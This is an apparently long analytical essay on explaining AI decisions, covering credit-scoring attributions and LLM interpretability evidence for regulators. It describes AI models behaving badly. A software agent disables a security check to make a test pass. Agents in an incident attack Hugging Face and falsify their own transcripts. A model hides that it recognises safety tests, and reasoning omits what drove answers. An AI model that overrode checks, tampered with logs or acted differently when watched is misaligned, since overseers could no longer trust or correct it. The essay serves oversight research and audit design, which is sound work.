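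The two kinds of explanation can conflict. Suppose a bank's data include the same missed payments twice, once from its own books and once from a credit agency. Either entry alone lowers the applicant's score by 100 points, and both together also lower it by 100. High debt lowers it by another 60, for a total of 160. One explanation cites the bank's own record of the missed payments, and the other cites the debt.

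- On sufficiency, the missed payments win, because that entry alone accounts for 100 of the 160 points and the debt alone for only 60.
- On comprehensiveness, the debt wins. Removing it gives back 60 points, while removing one record of the missed payments gives back none, since the other is still there.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an explanation to be "faithful" is incomplete until people decide what the explanation claims and which comparisons matter to its reader. They apply this to a procedure proposed by a US bank, which picks the reasons for a refusal by averaging Shapley values over reference applicants. The legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. This result is more useful than another ranking of methods because a supervisor could ask the bank to justify each open choice.

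Rankings also vary between models. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of Taiwanese credit card data, found that the strongest and weakest variables kept similar ranks across models, while those in the middle often moved a lot. An American refusal letter typically gives up to four reasons, so the first is probably less likely than the last to change with the model.

Feature rankings can also change over time. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) compared yearly SHAP rankings and found correlations of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. In the worst case, two lists of the ten most important features still had nine in common. Income and employment gained influence during downturns, while the credit score lost some. These shifts aren't necessarily errors, because a different model may actually use the data differently, and so may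 the same model when its applicants change.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) goes further and treats instability as unavoidable whenever a simpler function approximates a complex one. He adds that people who challenge a LIME or SHAP explanation are challenging only an approximation of the model. This is a fair description of LIME, whose formula gave the applicant 587 points instead of 580. It is less accurate for exact Shapley values, because −70 and −50 were calculated entirely from scores from the bank's own model, but these values have the weakness that several different sets of them can be correct.

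### Manipulation and opposed interests

A program often has to score made-up records to calculate an attribution. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of a credit card's balance, its limit and the share of the limit in use. If a program replaces the limit but not the other two, the share no longer equals the balance divided by the limit, and no real applicant could have that record. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore treat the three as one block.

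Slack, Hilgard and co-authors (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how a dishonest lender could exploit these artificial records. They built a model with a detector that guesses whether a record is real or artificial. The model bases its decision only on a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, if the record seems real, and on a harmless feature if it seems artificial. Because LIME and SHAP mostly test the model on artificial records, their explanations can rank the harmless feature first while the model discriminates against real applicants.

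The researchers tried this on three datasets, which covered criminal defendants, crime in American communities, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The deception worked better against LIME than against SHAP. But a simpler check would expose the deception without any explanation method: an examiner with the model and the 1,000 real applications could compare the approval rates of men and women.

A lender can mislead people even when its model isn't rigged. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and co-authors, 2022) points out that the giver and the recipient of an explanation often want opposite things. The lender wants to close the matter, while the applicant may be looking for grounds to complain. Since the lender picks the method, its settings and the reference, it can try several explanations and send the most convenient one.

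In the worked example, suppose low income is closely linked to belonging to an ethnic minority in the area, and the bank would rather not mention income. It can choose the low-income applicant with 660 points as its reference and write that debt was the only reason for the rejection. It can defend that choice because this applicant is the closest to the cutoff of the three who passed.

Bordt and co-authors conclude that post-hoc methods are unsuitable for the law's purposes wherever interests conflict. I think that is right for attributions when the bank can freely choose the method and the reference group, but too strong as a general rule. A regulator could fix both in advance for all lenders, which would remove most of the bank's room to select a favorable explanation. The regulator's choice would still be partly arbitrary, but the bank could no longer change the method or reference group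 for each complaint.

### What a feature weight leaves open

The Shapley value of −70 does not show whether an extra €1,000 of income would raise the applicant's score, though it may seem to. The value is calculated from scores at only two incomes, the applicant's and the ordinary one. Two models could have exactly the same Shapley values even if, between those incomes, one model's score rises steadily and the other's first dips because past borrowers just above some income had defaulted more often.

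Bilodeau, Jaques and co-authors (2024) proved this formally in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers every attribution method whose values add up to the gap and whose values for the sum of two models equal the two models' values added together. Shapley values meet both conditions. Such a method can do no better than guessing at questions like the applicant's when the class of models is sufficiently varied, as it is for neural networks.

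Guessing here means answering without using the explanation. Someone who guesses "the score would rise" 70 per cent of the time is right for 70 per cent of the models where it would rise and 30 per cent of those where it wouldn't. The two figures add up to 100 per cent however often the person guesses "rise". By the theorem, a person who relies on the attribution can't be sure of a higher total.

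This worst-case result doesn't show that attributions mislead people about most real credit models. A bank can also rule out the dip by requiring that a higher income never lower the score, but then the applicant doesn't need a Shapley value to know that more income can't hurt. Bilodeau and co-authors recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the model for it directly. For the applicant, that means adding €1,000 to the income and running the model again.

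*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) treats an explanation as informative only if it restricts the model's possible behavior more than the prediction alone does. This is a stricter requirement than faithfulness. For example, "The model refused you because its output was a refusal" is faithful but tells the applicant nothing beyond the decision itself.

Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine learning theorist in Tübingen and one of Bordt's co-authors, is due to speak on the subject at NeurIPS in December 2026. According to the abstract of her talk, *Why informative explanations only exist for simple functions*, most widely used post-hoc explanations are informative only if the model's decision function is already simple. If so, they work best on the models that least need them. She proposes adding concrete, valid interpretations to explanations. A bank might give a range of incomes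 over which it has checked that its sentence about debt holds.

### Matching the methods to legal duties

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul compared ten methods with the AI Act in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (April 2026). They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, decided which properties each article requires, and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. In their reading, Article 86, which gives affected people a right to an explanation, requires faithfulness, stability and brevity but not completeness. The last column of the table follows from their ratings and formula. DiCE, also in the table, is a program that produces several counterfactuals.

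| Method | Names only features that mattered | Misses none that mattered | Stability | Resistance to manipulation | Brevity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scores highest for the instructions and oversight that Articles 13 and 14 require (0.84) and for the technical file (0.76). LIME and DiCE don't qualify for the technical file because they explain single cases, and the file has to describe the whole model.

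The scores are expert opinions expressed as numbers. ChatGPT-4o drafted them, and the researchers changed every one and warn that a high score doesn't prove compliance. The top mark for SHAP's faithfulness applies only to exact values, and it doesn't help the bank choose between (−70, −50) and (0, −80), since both are exact. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, such as whether a loan officer could overrule it, and no calculation on the model's inputs can provide that.

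Lawyers have been less impressed than one might expect from these scores. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars explanations from current methods and asked whether these would satisfy the GDPR. The scholars found the explanations hard to understand and poorly suited to exercising a person's rights, and the researchers couldn't conclude that any of the methods complies. Individual scholars' views ranged from scepticism to optimism.

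Different laws require explanations for different purposes. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived separate requirements from company directors' duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a later review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research trying to connect law and explanation methods fails to do so. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The EU AI Act, Stakeholder Needs, and Explainable AI* that researchers mostly design explanations for the person using a system, whereas the Act mostly places duties on providers and deployers.

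The explanation software may need regulating too. Gyevnar and colleagues note that many explanation methods meet the Act's definition of an AI system. It is unclear whether a provider must have the explainer assessed separately or together with the model, and who is at fault if the model works properly but the explainer's output is false.

Górski makes the most far-reaching objection: a bank that sends out feature weights may comply with the law on paper while the customer learns nothing useful. He calls this a "regulatory fiction" and wants banks to justify their decisions instead. A judge has to set out the facts, the applicable rules and an argument that leads from them to the judgment, but doesn't have to describe which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert has decided, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't simply cite a score either. *An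 Uninterpretable Right*, a 2025 paper on the same rights, similarly calls them reassuring but misleading.

Górski is right that −70 and −50 are not reasons a customer can use. The bank would still have to explain why that much debt is too much for a loan of this size. But a justification that nobody compares with the model can be false, as the readable account CK received apparently was. A bank therefore needs a faithful account of the model before it writes its justification. A counterfactual checked by rerunning the model is probably the safest basis for the letter, because it is short and true, and the CJEU has indicated that it could accept something similar.

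### Finding faults in a model

Engineers looking for faults in their own model want the true answer, so they have no reason to pick a convenient explanation. They can also try several methods and references, then test what the explanations suggest.

The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them comes from the LIME paper. Ribeiro and co-authors trained it badly on purpose and showed some of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture that mattered most, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Anyone can recognise snow in a photograph, but it takes more expertise to spot a suspicious pattern in 20 columns of credit data.

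Górski cites research in which banks preferred simpler models that were accurate enough, and used explanations more to improve those models than to inform customers. The yearly SHAP rankings can serve the same purpose. If employment status suddenly ranks higher than it did last year, the bank's validators know to investigate it, even if they can't yet tell whether the economy or a data error caused the change.

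Attribution can also uncover an error in one person's file. If debt has a large negative attribution and the applicant repaid their largest loan in March, the bank has probably used old data. To spot this, the applicant needs only the name of the feature and the value the bank had on record, not the exact attributions.

The methods are harder to use when the input is text, because the features are words. Górski recalls experiments in which lawyers received documents with the passages that had most influenced a model highlighted, and were unsure how to interpret the highlighting. The software agent had read hundreds of files and messages before it switched off the security check. A list of the words that made this command more likely might point the engineer to the failing test, but it would not show whether the agent had recognised the check as a safeguard.

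## Looking inside large language models: what can be shown to a regulator

To find out whether the software agent recognised the security check as a safeguard, researchers would have to look inside its language model. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to trace a neural network's behaviour to its internal parts and their interactions. A regulator might hope they can show that a model contains a certain mechanism, show that it contains no mechanism of a dangerous kind, or explain why it produced a particular output. These tasks require very different amounts of evidence.

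### From Dallas to Austin

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them layer by layer. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that stands for something people can recognise, such as a place or a rhyme. Researchers long doubted that single neurons could serve as features, because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many of them.

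In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a second, more readable model to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The imitation replaces the neurons with 30 million features, few of which are active at once. The researchers named features by reading passages that activate them. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features raise or lower one another's activity as the model produces its answer. A path through the graph suggests a circuit, a set of connected internal parts that carry out one identifiable computation. The graph contains an error term wherever the imitation differs from the original, and nobody can interpret these terms.

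Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku writes "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. An attribution graph of the model's computation showed both a direct path from Dallas to Austin and a path through Texas. On the second path, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the word "Austin".

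Because the graph describes the imitation, the researchers tested the steps on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then ran the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features in the original prompt with these, Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so it is good evidence that Claude identifies the state as an intermediate step.

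Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are all successes, which the researchers call "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in a certain context. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, people needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of tens of words, whereas the software agent had read hundreds of files.

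The original method also did not explain the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves from one word to another. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of these patterns. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, so the approach no longer depends on one laboratory's work.

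### What single neurons do

An imitation of a model takes effort to train and adds its own errors, so reading the model's neurons directly would be simpler. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons can describe a computation as compactly as learned features. They traced how a model gets from a city to its state to the state's capital, and could change the answer by changing neurons.

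In October Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to establish the standard view with examples such as a neuron that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks researchers misread these examples, and that this neuron detected a V shape common to both. In language models, he found neurons that started with one idea and expanded to related ones during training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", in which the sequence "iy" doesn't appear.

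Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate halves. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project he started in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the analyst to ignore it. He presents this account as a working hypothesis.

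*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password cracker and the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. However, the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so a neuron whose role is clear accounts for only a small part of most answers.

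Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that analysts could make the task manageable by concentrating on the rest. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models and found that larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many for each piece of text as the smallest.

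Other researchers dispute how much of this amounts to understanding. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because someone can know what nearly every part does without knowing what thousands of them do together. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of Goodfire's findings should transfer to laboratories' own models, but notes that outsiders can't check this while the designs are secret.

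### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

The EU AI Act requires the technical file for a high-risk system to describe the system's general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether analysts who studied the same model with the same tool would file the same description. The model was GPT-2 small, from 2019. The task was indirect object identification, a standard exercise in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

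Circuit-finding software estimates how much the answer depends on each connection between the model's components, and keeps the connections that matter most. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. An analyst has to make seven choices:

- the formula that ranks the connections;
- how to disable a connection, for instance by replacing its value with an average;
- how to alter the sentences used for comparison;
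- how to measure the effect on the answer;
- the threshold for keeping a connection;
- the wording of the prompts;
- the random sample of prompts.

Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the plan before the main run. One of the ranking formulas failed to run, which left 15,840 combinations. Fewer than half of these, 7,561, produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and where in the model it mostly lies.

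The analyses yielded nine different statements. The most common, with 41.1 per cent, located the behaviour in a large circuit in the early layers. The next, with 28.5 per cent, located it in a small circuit in the late layers. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses give statement $c$, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

$$F = 1-\frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)} \approx 1-(0.411^2+0.285^2+\dots)\approx 0.73 .$$

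With nine equally common statements it would be 0.89, so 0.73 is close to the worst possible result.

Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits succeeded on the same sentences, because the disagreement would matter less if different circuits still did the same job. Their results matched about 60 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance. The median pair shared only 4 per cent of its connections.

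A regulator could prescribe some of the choices. Using the same measure of the effect reduced disagreement most, but two analyses still disagreed 59.4 per cent of the time. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the figure fell to 27.1 per cent. Circuits made of randomly chosen connections would have disagreed 38.2 per cent of the time, so the analysed circuits contain information about the model.

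Mahale proposes a test for whether such evidence is fit to file. The provider declares the range of defensible analyses and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then calculates the share of analyses behind the most common statement. For a tolerance $\alpha$, the evidence passes if

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N} \ge 1-\alpha .$$

At the study's most lenient tolerance, 20 per cent, the share had to reach 80 per cent, but it was 41.1 per cent. A much vaguer statement written for affected people, with only two possible versions, also failed, at 72.9 per cent.

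This test spares a regulator from having to decide which analysis is correct. But a provider could pass by declaring a narrow range, so someone else should set the range or at least challenge it. Agreement can also be uninformative. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but so would random selections of that size, because they touch every component in the model. A provider should therefore have to report how often a random selection passes.

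The study covers one small, old model and one task, and Mahale doesn't know whether disagreement would be higher or lower in larger models. A supervisor would also rarely care which layers a behaviour comes from. The Dallas experiment tested a more useful claim, that changing a named intermediate step predictably changes the answer.

### Auditable and actionable evidence

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism. A third paper later found both partly correct, though their methods had made the two accounts impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failures and criticism at any time, and gradually derive guidelines for auditors from this material. The guidelines would require analysts to report negative cases,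 test an explanation on new data, and change the supposed mechanism to see whether the output changes.

They would also have to run the method on a network with random parameters, because several common interpretability methods give plausible explanations even of networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out this problem and takes its name from a brain scan in which faulty statistics made a dead salmon seem to respond to human emotions.

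*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) judges research by whether it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It calls for researchers to name the decision and who would make it, then to try it and compare the result with simpler methods. A regulator could use the same standard when deciding what to request. For example, evidence that a model recognises safety tests is a reason to discount its test results, whereas the finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact" does not help an examiner decide anything.

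### Internal evidence in the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic obtained evidence of that kind before it released Claude Opus 4.6. It used natural language autoencoders, a method that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model describes an activation in ordinary English, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate.

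The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so in its answer. The researchers confirmed these cases with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI auditors had to identify what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Auditors with access to such descriptions did better than those without.

A fluent description can still contain false details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that the reconstruction test shows only that a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A description might correctly report that the software agent was editing a failing check but wrongly add that the agent thought the check was obsolete. The reconstruction could still be good because the gist is right. The independent confirmation in the Opus 4.6 audit therefore matters more than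 the reconstruction score.

Anthropic also chose which findings to publish about its own product. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's parameters and activations, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. To check the Opus 4.6 findings, a regulator would need that access or an independent auditor who had it.

### Presence, absence and cause

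In favourable cases, researchers can now show that a language model contains a particular mechanism. They have to state what the mechanism does, change it inside the model, and find that the output changes as expected, while changes to unrelated parts have no such effect. The result holds for the model and the kind of prompt they tested, so a developer who retrains the model has to repeat the work.

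These methods cannot show that a large language model contains no dangerous mechanism. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million halves by Cammarata's way of counting. Even if only 2 to 4 per cent of the halves were unexplained, as the optimistic figures suggest, that would leave about 65,000 to 130,000 of them. A complete list of labels would not rule out danger either, because a harmful plan may combine parts that are each harmless, such as knowledge of file permissions and knowledge of how auditors work.

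A clean audit is still worth something. Suppose a supervisor puts the chance that a model has a hidden harmful goal at 10 per cent, and that auditors found such goals in 80 per cent of the test models in which colleagues had planted one. If they never raise false alarms and find nothing in the new model, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.2}{0.1\times0.2+0.9}\approx 2\% .$$

This assumes that a goal that arose in ordinary training is as easy to find as a planted one. The assumption is hard to test because nobody knows which real models have a goal that arose this way.

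Internal evidence is better at refuting claims that a model lacks something. Some developers use "unlearning" to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, then cite its poor answers to test questions as evidence that the knowledge is gone. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that had undergone unlearning to make them worse at cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A regulator who relied on the test scores would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

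A proof of absence would need a nearly complete account of a model, and two leading teams have turned to other work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

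Researchers can explain why a model produced a particular output for some short prompts, as in the Dallas example, but not yet for an agent's long task. Descriptions of activations cover more text but don't establish what caused the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) questions whether they explain a model's behaviour at all. Even if a description shows that the software agent registered the word "security", the agent may have switched off the check for an unrelated reason. To test whether the word mattered, researchers would have to suppress that information and see whether the agent acted differently.

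### Steering by features and steering by instructions

If developers can find the feature for a behaviour, they can try to control the behaviour by strengthening or weakening that feature. This is called steering. Two simple examples are replacing Texas with California and the correction that made Llama-3-8B's output less negative.

For most purposes, written instructions work better than steering a model through its internal activations. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at getting a model to produce a requested concept. Shone and Dunlap report that steering with single neurons works about as well as methods that need their own training. Steering can therefore skip that training, but this doesn't show that it beats a clear prompt. Strong interventions can also have side effects. In the capital-city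 experiments, some replacements that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention to change the answer, perhaps because they fitted the model's circuit less naturally.

Steering is more useful where an instruction wouldn't work, such as telling a model to forget that it is being tested. In its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal representations connected with recognising artificial situations, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. This gave the company a better estimate of how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test.

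A company could also use selected neurons to detect harmful text and raise an alarm, without steering the model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that such neurons generally recognised harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that rents its model would need the provider to run this detection.

### Written reasoning as a candidate explanation

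Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is the most convenient explanation of an agent's behaviour because anyone can read it. But it is also an output of the model, and in any given case it may not faithfully describe how the model reached its result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists reasoning that merely rationalises a result as one way agents fail to be transparent.

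In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

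Lindsey and colleagues found a similar failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku using an attribution graph, which traces a model's internal computation. They asked Claude to check a calculation whose last step was to multiply a cosine by five, and told it that the user had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied it by five. The graph showed that Claude had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. The written steps look like an ordinary calculation, so a reader without the graph would have no reason to suspect them.

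Both tests used short questions that a model can answer without writing much down. A model may have to write out its plan to carry out a long task, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did describe what they were doing. The 2026 measurements suggest that this need is shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings concern how much a reader can detect, so they aren't directly comparable with the 25 and 39 per cent figures.

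Researchers hope that internal readings can fill the gap. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether descriptions of a model's activations reveal that a hint misled the model or that the model made something up without saying so. Its changes to the method improved the results and reduced the number of false claims. All the auditing results improved at first, but some got worse with longer training. A provider that offers such descriptions as evidence should therefore show how the version it used performs on these tests.

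A company can also test written reasoning without access to the model's internals. Suppose the software agent wrote, "This check makes the test fail, so I will disable it." The engineer can restore the files and messages to their state just before that step and run the agent 20 times, then repair the failing test and run it another 20 times. If the agent disables the check 15 times in the first set and never in the second, the failing test very probably caused the edit. To find out whether the agent understood the purpose of the check, the engineer can add the comment "Protects customer payments" and see whether the agent leaves the check alone.

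### Records of an agent's work

These reruns are possible only if the company has kept the agent's inputs. With those inputs and records of approvals and tool calls (the commands an agent sends to other software), investigators can answer many of the questions that come up after an incident without explaining how the model computed its outputs.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
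|---|---|---|
| Instructions, files and messages the agent received | Whether the agent had been told that the check protects payments | Whether this information affected the edit |
| Tool calls and their results | What the agent did, when, and what happened next | Why it chose that command |
| Approvals | Who allowed the edit, and what the request contained | Whether that person read it |
| Written reasoning | What reason the model gave before the edit | Whether the reason matches the computation |

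For the payment software, the tool calls would show when the agent disabled the check, the bank's records would show which payments went out afterwards, and the approvals would show whether an engineer had let the change through. An investigator needs these facts to repair the harm and decide who was responsible, and could establish them even if the agent's written reasoning was unfaithful.

Some agents in the Hugging Face incident put false entries in their own transcripts, so a separate program that agents can't alter should write the logs. Syed and colleagues list inadequate audit trails as a governance failure because they leave investigators unable to reconstruct what happened.

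*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) proposes unalterable logs that also trace each decision to the circuits behind it. Companies can already keep unalterable logs. Circuit tracing is much further off, because analysts can disagree widely about a single behaviour in GPT-2 small. Adding it too early could produce what the paper calls "explanation theater", a convincing account that fails under scrutiny.

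The log also has to record the exact model version and settings. If the provider withdraws that version, the engineer can still read what the agent did but can no longer rerun the model to test why.

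## Whether an explanation lets a person contest a decision

An engineer with the right records can rerun a software agent to test why it acted, but a refused loan applicant usually has only a letter. Suppose the bank accurately explains in the letter that it would have approved the loan with one missed payment on file instead of three. The applicant can use this to improve a future application or to argue that the bank's decision was wrong.

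### Recourse and contestability

Contestability is a person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed, while recourse means changing something to get a different decision next time. For example, a rejected loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the loan was too risky, builds up a better payment record and reapplies, whereas one who contests the refusal argues that they would have repaid the loan and wants the bank to reverse its decision.

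Recourse and contestation need different information. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse depends on facts people can change, such as their debts, while a discrimination complaint often rests on facts they can't, such as age or ethnicity. One counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes. A bank also has less reason to withhold advice on recourse than to withhold evidence of its own errors.

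Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects to recourse advice even when it works. People who follow it get what they want, but they take it on authority and give the institution power over how they live. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents to stop drinking or move house if they want to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to comply, and no way to question whether the advice made sense. A bank has less power, but following its advice also leaves its rules unquestioned.

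### What makes a refusal wrong

The bank and the applicant need a shared standard for errors. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use the bank's own. A bank wants to lend to the people who will repay, so a decision is normatively correct if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't. The bank can't know this in advance, so it chooses how much risk to accept. A decision is epistemically correct, meaning correct given what the data can show, if the bank approves exactly when

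$$P(\text{repays}\mid x)>\tau .$$

Here $x$ stands for the applicant's true data, and $\tau$ is the lowest acceptable chance of repayment. For a bank that refuses anyone with a default risk above 10 per cent, $\tau$ is 0.9. The actual decision relies on a model's estimate of the applicant's chance of repayment and on the data in the bank's file, and either can be wrong.

The model estimated this applicant's risk of default at 20 per cent. If that estimate is right, the refusal was epistemically correct, but it was normatively incorrect for the 80 of every 100 people with the same data who would have repaid. Nobody can tell beforehand which 80 they are. To get the decision reversed, the applicant has to show that the estimate was wrong or left something out.

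### An error somewhere nearby

People often spot a suspicious explanation because it conflicts with a rule of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues pair three such rules with three explanation methods:

- Very similar applicants should get the same decision. A counterfactual may show that a tiny change would have reversed it.
- A higher income shouldn't make approval less likely. LIME may show that, for applicants like this one, the model treats it that way.
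- Some facts are reason enough to approve a loan. The Anchors method finds a set of facts that nearly always leads the model to the same decision for similar records, and these may lead it to refuse people who have good reasons on their side.

They prove that even if the rule of thumb is correct, such a conflict shows only that the model is wrong about some record near the applicant's. With LIME, that error may be in an estimate without changing any decision.

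In one example, a decision tree trained on German loan data refused someone who asked for 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. If the two requests deserve the same answer, the tree was wrong about one of them, but perhaps it should have refused both. The tree was also right in only 68 per cent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent.

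They also construct an example in which each applicant's true chance of repaying is known, and the bank should approve anyone whose chance is above 0.5. For applicants below 0.5, the model's estimate is twice the true chance. The bank therefore refuses an applicant with a true chance of 0.20, whose estimate is 0.40, but approves one with a true chance of 0.26, whose estimate is 0.52. The refused applicant can point to a real error, but if the model were corrected, the bank would still refuse them and would refuse the other applicant too.

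This result concerns reversing a decision. Huang and Grote propose a lower standard for contesting one, under which the evidence only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. Opposite answers to two nearly identical requests would meet that standard, but evidence that the model sometimes errs probably wouldn't, since most models do.

### When equally good models disagree

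Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. One is predictive multiplicity, the existence of equally good models that disagree about the same person. Since training starts from arbitrary parameter values, a bank that retrained its network would probably get a model that was about as accurate overall but refused some people the first model had not.

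Take an applicant just over the limit, with an estimated risk of 11 per cent. The bank trains its network 100 times, and 70 of the models refuse the loan while 30 approve it. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has a chance of being wrong of at least

$$\min(0.70,\,0.30)=0.30 .$$

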